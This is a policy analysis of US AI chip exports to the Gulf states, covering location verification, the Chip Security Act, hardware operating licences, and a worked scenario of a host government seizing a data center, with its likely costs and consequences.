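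Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100. Fleet Intelligence relies on communication delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to detect that a chip has moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to distinguish the Abu Dhabi campus from a nearby military base.

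Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It could read data from the chips but could not change how they worked. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software would let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export control office. At the time, the software covered a little over 100,000 chips worldwide, about a fifth of the number that the UAE was expected to import each year under the 2025 framework. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

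Nvidia did not name the affected companies in its announcement. Core42 (G42's cloud arm) and Humain probably count as neoclouds, because they rent out AI computing and are based outside the United States. Microsoft and AWS do not count as neoclouds, nor does an Emirati ministry that buys chips for its own use. If G42 became an American company to keep its export approval, it might also escape a requirement that Nvidia imposes only on foreign firms.

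The software records how heavily the chips are working, which could provide a little evidence of a gradual takeover. A sudden rise in use at a half-empty site would raise questions. But a commercial data center tries to keep its chips busy, so one customer could replace another with little change in the records.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had also used a simpler method, hiding tracking devices in some chip shipments that they thought might be diverted to China. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, proposes making location trackers an open and formal part of the agreement with the UAE. The United States had the bargaining power to ask for this while Emirati buyers were waiting for licences, but the July rule did not include it.

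### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 Congress was close to legally requiring location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The Senate version, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton, would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if a chip had been diverted or tampered with, or was not at the place stated in its licence. Stronger protections were to follow in a later phase. A press report reposted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* interpreted this as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches.

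Later versions of the bill gave the government more choice of method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have the Commerce Department issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The revised bill kept location verification and the duty to report diversion, and it required the department to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The bill did not require remote shutdown, though a study could eventually recommend it.

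The November draft offered three ways to track a chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Inspectors could visit the site, the company could formally state where its chips were, or the chip could answer location signals. A statement from G42 or Humain would depend on the honesty of a company close to the host government, while a signal from the chip would give Washington some independent evidence.

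In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Act would probably join the Senate version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported that his was the last approval needed, because the leaders of both chambers had already agreed.

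The Act was still not law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote on 4 December that Congress was about to publish the final defence bill. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects were good.

If it passes, the Act could restore some of the information Washington lost in July, since Faisal describes it as covering advanced chips shipped abroad in general. A rule that compares a chip's location with the address on its licence would not work for the Emirati defence ministry, which no longer needs a licence, so the Commerce Department would have to make buyers register an address some other way. Even then, Washington would mainly learn whether the chips were still in the UAE.

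### A licence that the chip itself enforces

Only a control inside the chip could directly stop a seized machine from computing. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licences" for AI chips. In one possible design, the manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a way to recognise the licence issuer's signature. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, signs a digital licence for that chip, valid for a set time or a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until the licence expires, then slows down or stops unless it receives a new one.

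Unlike a kill switch, this design can stop a chip without sending it a message. The issuer only has to refuse to renew the licence, so a host could not keep the chips running longer by cutting the site's connections. The length of the licences would determine how quickly the chips stopped. If a site's chips had 90-day licences with expiry dates spread evenly over the period, about half would still work 45 days after a seizure and none after 90. With weekly licences, all would stop within seven days.

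Short licences would also put honest customers at greater risk of a shutdown. If a war like the one with Iran cut a hospital's data center off from the issuer for two weeks, weekly licences would shut it down even though nobody had misused it. Longer licences would avoid this but would give a government that seized the site more time to use it.

A renewable licence could be even more useful against a gradual takeover. The issuer could require recent usage records or a completed inspection before each renewal, which would let Washington keep some of its leverage after delivery.

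The 2024 report argued that leading AI chips already contained much of the necessary technology, although manufacturers would have to make it more secure. A later proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) by James Petrie and colleagues, would add a separate processor that monitors how the AI chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Buyers could inspect the open-source design to see which rules it enforced. No Gulf site is known to use such a licence, and it would probably apply only to future chips because manufacturers did not design existing ones for it.

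### What manufacturers promise about physical access

Physical possession of a machine weakens all of these protections. AMD and Intel, which make the central processors in many confidential computing systems, say those systems are not designed to withstand certain physical attacks. They therefore expect customers to control access to the building.

Nvidia's May 2026 description of Fleet Intelligence explains how the service detects altered firmware and faulty settings, but does not claim that it would work against a hostile owner who controls the building. Nvidia designed the service for customers who want to know the condition of their own equipment and normally have no reason to deceive it. In a takeover, the controls would have to restrain the party holding the machines. A lab deciding whether to send weights to the Gulf should not assume that protection against a dishonest technician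 would also stop a government with unlimited access and skilled engineers.

### Nvidia's refusal and the case for controls

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's opposition to remote shutdown in a blog post on 5 August 2025, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Reber argued that criminals or hostile states could find and exploit such features, and that a single weakness could disable equipment far beyond the intended target. Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air traffic systems.

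Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way for officials to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone that its owner can erase remotely, because the owner chooses and controls that feature. He said a chip that has a kill switch is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

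The security argument is strong against a secret switch in every chip but weaker against an operating licence that the buyer knows about and agrees to, especially if only chips for certain countries require one. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could still give seized chips new licences, and a failure at the issuer could stop honest customers' machines. Using separate keys for different sites would limit the damage from a stolen key.

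Location checks are easier to defend because they do not let anyone stop the chip. Experts consulted by Reuters said that companies could verify location without weakening a chip's security, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that checks based on signal delay also protect users' privacy. Its main argument is that BIS now has to choose between restricting exports and accepting more smuggling, and that reliable location data would let the agency approve more sales. Supporters of the Act also noted in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that it follows recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

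Chipmakers have doubted that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require its own location software makes his account more credible.

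Nvidia announced that requirement under heavy political pressure. Its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive a week earlier, 11 days after reportedly forcing him to resign, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. On 3 December Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company did not change its published position on kill switches.

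Sellers also fear losing business. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that new American rules on remote access to chips had added another layer of compliance for honest customers. Those rules require licences to export chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Rudometkin was still willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval, and buyers will accept some monitoring in return for chips.

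Foreign governments may be less willing to accept a switch. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder. The Gulf states are friendlier to Washington, but they want computing they can rely on in a dispute with any foreign power, including the United States. They also have a Chinese alternative for some purposes. War on the Rocks reports that Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh became a practical first choice for some customers with tight deadlines when the Biden administration added scrutiny of foreign use of American clouds. It found no documented wave of departures, so this is evidence of a risk to sales rather than of large losses.

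The UAE has little reason to accept chips that need a built-in licence to run, now that its government and G42 can freely buy ordinary ones. Washington could still make such licences a condition of future sales, but only by reversing part of the July rule or persuading Nvidia to sell no other chips there. It has a better opportunity in Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs approval for most of the chips it wants. BIS could require location checks and foreign custody of keys in Humain's next export licence, because the technology for both already exists, but it could not yet require chips that stop working when their permission expires, because Nvidia does not make them.

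## A takeover worked through

The remote controls known to be in use in the Gulf could lock a host government out of an American operator's software and model weights, but they could not stop the chips from computing. The value of a seizure would therefore depend on how much work the chips could do, how long they would last and how the United States responded. Working through a hypothetical site gives rough answers to these three questions.

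### The site

Suppose the site draws 100 megawatts and holds 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the number that G42 and Humain could each buy under their November 2025 licences. An American cloud company owns and runs the chips in a local firm's building. An American lab uses some of the chips to run a closed model and stores the model's encrypted weights on the site's drives.

The power and the number of chips fit together. TrendForce's estimate of 1.94 kilowatts per chip covers only the servers. According to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Khazna's buildings use about 1.5 times as much electricity as the computers inside them, mainly because of cooling:

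35,000 chips × 1.94 kilowatts × 1.5 = 102 megawatts

That is 2.9 kilowatts per chip. Humain's expansion of up to 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026) would have about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each.

The chips would be worth at least $2 billion by CSIS's cost estimates. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to match 253,000 H100s. That phase would have about 100,000 Blackwell chips at TrendForce's power figure, so each chip matches roughly 2.5 H100s. The imaginary site would match about 88,000 H100s, which is less than half of the Colossus cluster in May 2025 and about 4 percent of the 2 million H100s that Epoch AI projects Stargate UAE will match at its full gigawatt. That projection assumes more computing per watt in the later phases.

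### The first hours

The operator can do the most at the start, while its connection still works. Administrators abroad can close accounts, stop the lab's model and destroy the keys to the stored weights within minutes. If soldiers cut the cables before anyone gives those commands, the operator has to rely on whatever it programmed the machines to do when they lose contact.

Electricity matters as much as the network. While a model is running, its weights sit in the chips' memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An employee who reached the emergency power switch could therefore keep the weights from the host almost as well as an administrator in Texas. A well-prepared host would cut the network, keep the power on and keep the staff away from the switch.

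It would then have to copy the weights out of the running machines. Confidential computing would make this harder, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that physical access makes side-channel attacks much easier. These attacks work out secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as changes in power use. The essay argues for building the most important AI data centers in the United States or close democratic allies.

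Nvidia can do nothing in these hours, because it has no command that stops a chip. The US government can call the host country's leaders, but its first concern would probably be the Americans in the building. An operator might tell its staff to cooperate for their own safety.

By the end of the day, the host has the building, the power supply, the network equipment and all 35,000 chips. If the operator acted in time, the drives hold only unreadable data. Otherwise, the host may also have a working copy of a leading American model, which it could move to another site or share with another government.

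### The first weeks

The host's engineers now have to wipe the servers, install new software and get thousands of machines to work together. They can download most of the software for free. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI had begun training at Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is a reasonable lower limit, since xAI had the manufacturers' help. The seized site already has its cables in place, but the engineers lack the passwords and documentation. The work would probably take them a few weeks to a few months.

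Keeping the cluster running is a separate skill. In ordinary large-scale training, every chip has to work at once, so a single failure stops the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 chips, close to the size of this site. It was interrupted 2.3 times per day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 35,000 chips, or 4,375 servers with eight chips each, would stop about ten times a day.

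Meta's automatic tools found faulty machines and restarted the job quickly enough that it was productive 95 to 97 percent of the time. If a less experienced team took an hour for each restart, it would lose ten hours a day. Some faults are much harder to find. At Meta, 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations came from seven servers, and engineers spent between several hours and several days tracing each cause.

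The host would probably begin by running finished models. This is easier than training one, because small groups of servers can answer requests independently and a failure affects only one group.

During these weeks, the operator can refuse to hand over passwords, recall its engineers and help its customers move elsewhere. Nvidia can stop supplying updates, spare parts and technical advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse new licences and start blacklisting the companies involved. In the UAE, it would also have to remove the government and its companies from Supplement No. 8, the list of recipients that need no licence. None of these steps slows the engineers working on the takeover much, because the machines they need are already in the building.

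### The first months

Deleting the American lab's model still leaves the host with chips that can run any open-weight model, and the host could have saved copies of several on a few drives before the seizure. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best released closed models, and further behind the leading labs' unreleased ones. After a successful deletion the host would therefore have a weaker model, which would matter for the hardest work but much less for translation, surveillance or routine programming. The best open-weight models were also Chinese, so a site whose American operators had rules against Chinese technology would then run on it.

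A few tens of thousands of chips are enough for serious government work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, judged exports on this scale a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the development of leading models in the United States. But it noted that this many chips would still be enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that a country could use chips allocated for civilian purposes to start military programmes.

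The host could also train models of its own. A site's training capacity is the number of calculations it can do in a given time:

training capacity = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. This estimate starts from the H100, which scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure of performance. The measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Dividing the score by 16 gives about 990 trillion operations per second for the H100, and a Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast.

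Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Allowing for interruptions, a very good team at the seized site might average 40 percent. A team that had the same software but lost ten hours a day would average about 23 percent, and one with worse software perhaps 20.

| | 20 percent utilisation | 40 percent utilisation |
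|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1.75 × 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| Operations in a year | 5.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 66 days | 33 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double these totals, though it is harder to do well. Patel and Nishball (2025) caution in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that Blackwell's advantage over the previous generation is less simple than Nvidia's marketing suggests, so the real totals could be lower.

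The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The host could carry out a training run of that size within one to two months of getting the cluster to work. The resulting model might not be good, because a good model also takes data, experienced researchers and many smaller experiments. By late 2026 American labs had far larger clusters, so the site could support a respectable national programme, but not one that would overtake them.

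### The first years

How quickly the chips wear out depends on the yearly failure rate. If the host gets no replacements:

surviving chips = 35,000 × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years

Nobody has published a yearly failure rate for a large Blackwell cluster, but older hardware gives a range. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Goedecke, cites a study of the Titan supercomputer in Tennessee, where more than 95 percent of the best-cooled chips survived three years, a loss of at most 1.7 percent a year. Titan's chips drew much less power than Blackwell's and ran cooler.

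Meta's data imply a higher rate. At eight chips per server, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day comes to 10.5 interruptions per 100 chips per year. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 214 of the 678 interruptions to the chips or their memory, which gives 3.3 faults per 100 chips per year. A December 2025 report in SpaceDaily put the annual rate in an earlier Meta study at 9 percent. Both Meta figures probably overstate permanent losses, because a restart or repair fixes many faults.

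| Yearly failure rate | Chips left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (Titan) | 34,400 | 33,300 | 32,100 |
| 3.3 percent (Meta, 2026) | 33,800 | 31,600 | 29,600 |
| 9 percent (earlier Meta study) | 31,900 | 26,400 | 21,800 |

Even at the highest failure rate, 9 percent a year, three quarters of the chips would still work after three years. Over that time the site could perform between 1.4 × 10^27 operations (at 20 percent utilisation and 9 percent annual failures) and 3.2 × 10^27 (at 40 percent utilisation and 1.7 percent annual failures).

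Fewer chips would be in use at any moment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on one American supercomputer, projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with failures. A host that could not buy extra chips would have to hold some back, leaving about 29,000 to 33,000 for work at the start. It would also need cables, drives and cooling parts, but it could buy many of those from other countries or take them from broken servers.

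Obsolescence would reduce the site's value faster than breakdowns would. A financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily estimated that AI chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. The $2 billion of hardware would by then be worth $200 million to $300 million. That loss would matter less to a government that wanted to use the chips rather than sell them. Goedecke points out that old chips can keep doing useful work, and that the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. In 2030 the host would still have a working data center, though one much less capable than its rivals' data centers.

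### If the host gives orders to the staff

The outcome changes if the host leaves the operator in place and orders its local staff to cooperate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. If a ministry used such a power to obtain a fifth of the cluster under a false customer name, it would get 7,000 working chips, experienced engineers to maintain them, and updates from Nvidia. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform 2.2 × 10^26 operations in a year and pass 10^26 in about five and a half months.

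The ministry could do even better by asking for an account with the American lab's closed model. It could then use a leading model without stealing the weights, and it would get the lab's improvements with each update. An open seizure would probably end that access on the first day. The lab might notice suspicious requests and close the account, but a ministry drafting reports or writing software would not look unusual.

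The United States could easily stop this arrangement but would find it hard to discover. The ministry still works through the operator's system, so an administrator abroad could end its access in minutes. But the local engineers who know about it may face prison if they tell anyone, and there is no public event for Washington to respond to. In Saudi Arabia, the hidden use might at least breach an export licence. But in the UAE, the government has been an approved recipient since July 2026, so BIS would need evidence of a forbidden purpose.

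*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Veld and Baker, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that American operators give Washington a way to regulate chips that have already left the country. This leverage helps against a secret order only if the operator's headquarters can see what its local staff are doing. A company could make that more likely by requiring two people in different countries to approve every large new account, and by sending usage logs abroad automatically.

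### If the host already owns the chips

Suppose G42 or Humain owns the 35,000 chips and an American company only runs or rents them. The host doesn't have to seize anything, because its company can end the contract, pay whatever damages it sets and bring in its own engineers. The American side can still withdraw its software and destroy its keys, so the host loses the closed model, as it would in a seizure.

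With a few months' notice, local engineers could learn the system before the Americans left, avoiding most of the early delays. Nvidia would have no obvious reason to stop supplying parts and updates to a customer that had bought its chips lawfully. Nobody could bring a claim for the value of the hardware, since no foreign owner would have lost it. The US government would have to decide whether to punish a partner for ending a commercial contract.

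Washington could still refuse Humain's next licence, and that might be enough to make the Saudi government negotiate. In the UAE, Washington would first have to take back permission it had already given, and the UAE government can also buy chips outright.

### Penalties and prevention

Most of the American responses would hurt the host country without stopping the machines. They can deter a seizure only if the host's leaders believe beforehand that the United States would carry them out.

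| Response | Cost to the host | Effect on the 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | High while it expects many more | None |
| No parts, updates or support | Moderate | Gradual decline |
| Sanctions and frozen assets | Potentially very high | None |
| Loss of defence ties | Very high while Iran is a threat | None |
| Investment claims | Perhaps the price of the chips, years later | None |
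| Closed accounts and destroyed keys | Loss of the closed model | None once the host installs new software |
| Sabotage or attack | Loss of the site | Stops them |

The United States could freeze assets quickly. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency and block a foreign government's property without waiting for Congress. In November 1979 President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets ten days after militants took the American embassy in Tehran. The money became an important part of the 1981 settlement, which also created a tribunal in The Hague that has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

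BIS values the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, about 500 times the price of the chips at the imaginary site. Both Gulf states tie their currencies to the dollar, so sanctions on their main banks could cause a financial crisis. But freezing Gulf investments would also hurt American companies, since state-backed Gulf investors own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Sanctions on Saudi oil would raise prices worldwide. Washington would be more likely to sanction a few officials and companies, as in 2018, when it sanctioned 17 Saudis over the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi but not the crown prince.

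Defence ties may be the most serious loss, because both states rely on American air defences and Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours in 2026. The United States has restricted defence cooperation as a penalty before. In 2019 it removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defence missiles. Turkey lost the aircraft but kept the missiles for years, and a Gulf government could likewise keep the chips after losing its fighters.

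Most ways to stop the machines are violent. According to Brookings, damaging the cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The United States could do that with a cyberattack or a missile, and the strikes on Amazon's sites showed how hard the repairs can be. Attacking a partner that hosts American troops would be an extreme response to losing 35,000 chips, though perhaps not to losing a leading model's weights. The other way to prevent use is a chip that stops working when its licence expires, but no manufacturer sells one.

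### Which investment treaties apply

The cloud company would want compensation, and many investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a government directly before an international tribunal. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that these treaties typically forbid a state to expropriate an investment without prompt, adequate and effective compensation. The ban may also cover indirect measures, such as arbitrarily cancelling a permit so that the investment loses its value.

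Protection under the treaties depends on the investor's nationality, which is a problem for American companies because the United States has no bilateral investment treaty in force with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Its framework agreements on trade and investment with both countries provide for talks between officials but give companies no right to bring a claim.

Both Gulf states have investment treaties with other countries, including France, Germany and Japan. An American company might qualify for protection under one of these treaties if it held the data center through a real subsidiary in the treaty country and the treaty's wording allowed it. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to set up such a structure before a dispute becomes foreseeable. A company that moved its shares in the data center to a French subsidiary after a ministry's first threats would probably be too late. None of the American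 operators has said publicly which subsidiary holds its Gulf assets.

Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both members, and the courts of every member state must enforce ICSID's awards. But Saudi Arabia declared when it joined that it reserved the right not to submit questions about oil or acts of sovereignty. A later treaty in which Saudi Arabia agreed to arbitration could override that declaration, though its lawyers would certainly cite the declaration anyway.

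Without a treaty, the company could rely on an arbitration clause in a contract that a state body had signed. It could also sue in the United States, where an exception to sovereign immunity allows some claims over property taken in violation of international law, provided there is a commercial link to the United States. Collecting from a foreign state is difficult even after winning, and political risk insurance might pay sooner.

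The usual remedy in a treaty case is money, so the government would keep the chips even if the investor won its whole claim. An award of $2 billion would amount to a forced sale at roughly the market price. The prospect of such an award could deter a government that wanted to get chips cheaply, but not one that had no other way to get them because nobody would sell to it.

### Would a Gulf government try?

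In June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that placing the largest clusters in the Middle East risked "these dictatorships physically seizing the datacenters" once the race intensified to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected the governments to use the seized machines to build and run AGI themselves. He compared having the data center abroad to storing nuclear weapons there, while making the chips abroad was more like having uranium deposits there.

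*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the danger as real but smaller. Amodei ranks non-democratic countries with large data centers third among the actors who might misuse powerful AI, behind China's Communist Party and democracies with advanced AI. These governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI models inside for their own ends. But he notes that running leading models at scale doesn't give a country the ability to develop better ones. He thinks such sites pose little risk unless they are very large, and accepts that they could help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them. He still urges caution about placing very large ones where the rule of law is weaker. Anthropic publicly supported the Diffusion Rule and now has Gulf investors, so it has commercial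 interests on both sides of the issue.

Amodei is closer to right about a 100-megawatt site, which could run open-weight models for a whole government but is too small to outcompete clusters many times its size. Aschenbrenner was writing about the clusters developers would use to train the most advanced systems, and the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could be one of them.

In Just Security in May 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and a co-author listed seizure last among the things the Gulf states might do if the deals went wrong. They could also freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers, and either would hurt them less than seizure. A few months later, Winter-Levy told Arab News that the Gulf would remain dependent on foreign technology for the foreseeable future, above all on advanced chips that only the United States could then supply at scale.

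That dependence is the main reason to doubt that a Gulf government would attempt a takeover. War on the Rocks argues that reliance on American systems gives Washington "real veto power", and Patel and colleagues expected the 2025 deals to pull both states closer to the United States. Neither article discusses seizure, but the reasoning applies to it. Under the 2025 framework, the UAE could import up to 500,000 chips a year. At that rate, the imaginary site's 35,000 chips equal less than four weeks of imports, or about four months of G42's own share. If a seizure led to a one-year cut-off, the UAE would give up as many as 14 chips for each one it took.

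An open seizure would also put the government's air defences and foreign investments at risk, and scare away engineers and future partners. Seizing a single site of this size openly would make little sense for either government in late 2026.

The argument weakens as the number of chips in the country grows. A full Abu Dhabi campus might hold more than 2 million chips, which is more than four years of deliveries at the framework's rate. Seizing them all could be worth more to the host than waiting for the next shipments, especially if most of the chips were new. The argument would weaken further if the host expected to lose its supply anyway, for example because a new American president had promised to restore the export controls, since the threat of a cut-off would then no longer deter it.

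The outcome would also depend on whether the host had another chip supplier. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) quotes Goodrich, an analyst who expects the Gulf states always to hedge between Washington and Beijing. In 2025 China had few chips to offer them. Just Security put that year's production of Huawei's main AI chips at about 400,000, probably less than China itself needed, and the first announced deployment abroad involved only 3,000. If China could export hundreds of thousands of good chips a year, a host could replace much of what the US withheld, though China could not so easily replace American air defences.

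The United States could also come to depend on the host states. Brookings warns that if much of America's AI industry comes to rely on sites abroad, the hosts will gain leverage that is hard to undo. According to Just Security, the July 2026 rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. A host in that position could gain a lot by hinting that it might restrict access. Aschenbrenner had already written that a threat would put AI at a dictator's whim even if nobody carried it out. Hinting would hurt the host far less than a seizure, so the host's own dependence on the United States is a much weaker deterrent to it.

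All of this assumes that the rulers value what they would lose. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have had stable governments for decades, but Iran also seemed stable, and was one of Washington's closest partners in the region, until the revolution of 1979. A government that came to power by opposing the United States would inherit the chips, and it might already have accepted the loss of American arms sales and investment.
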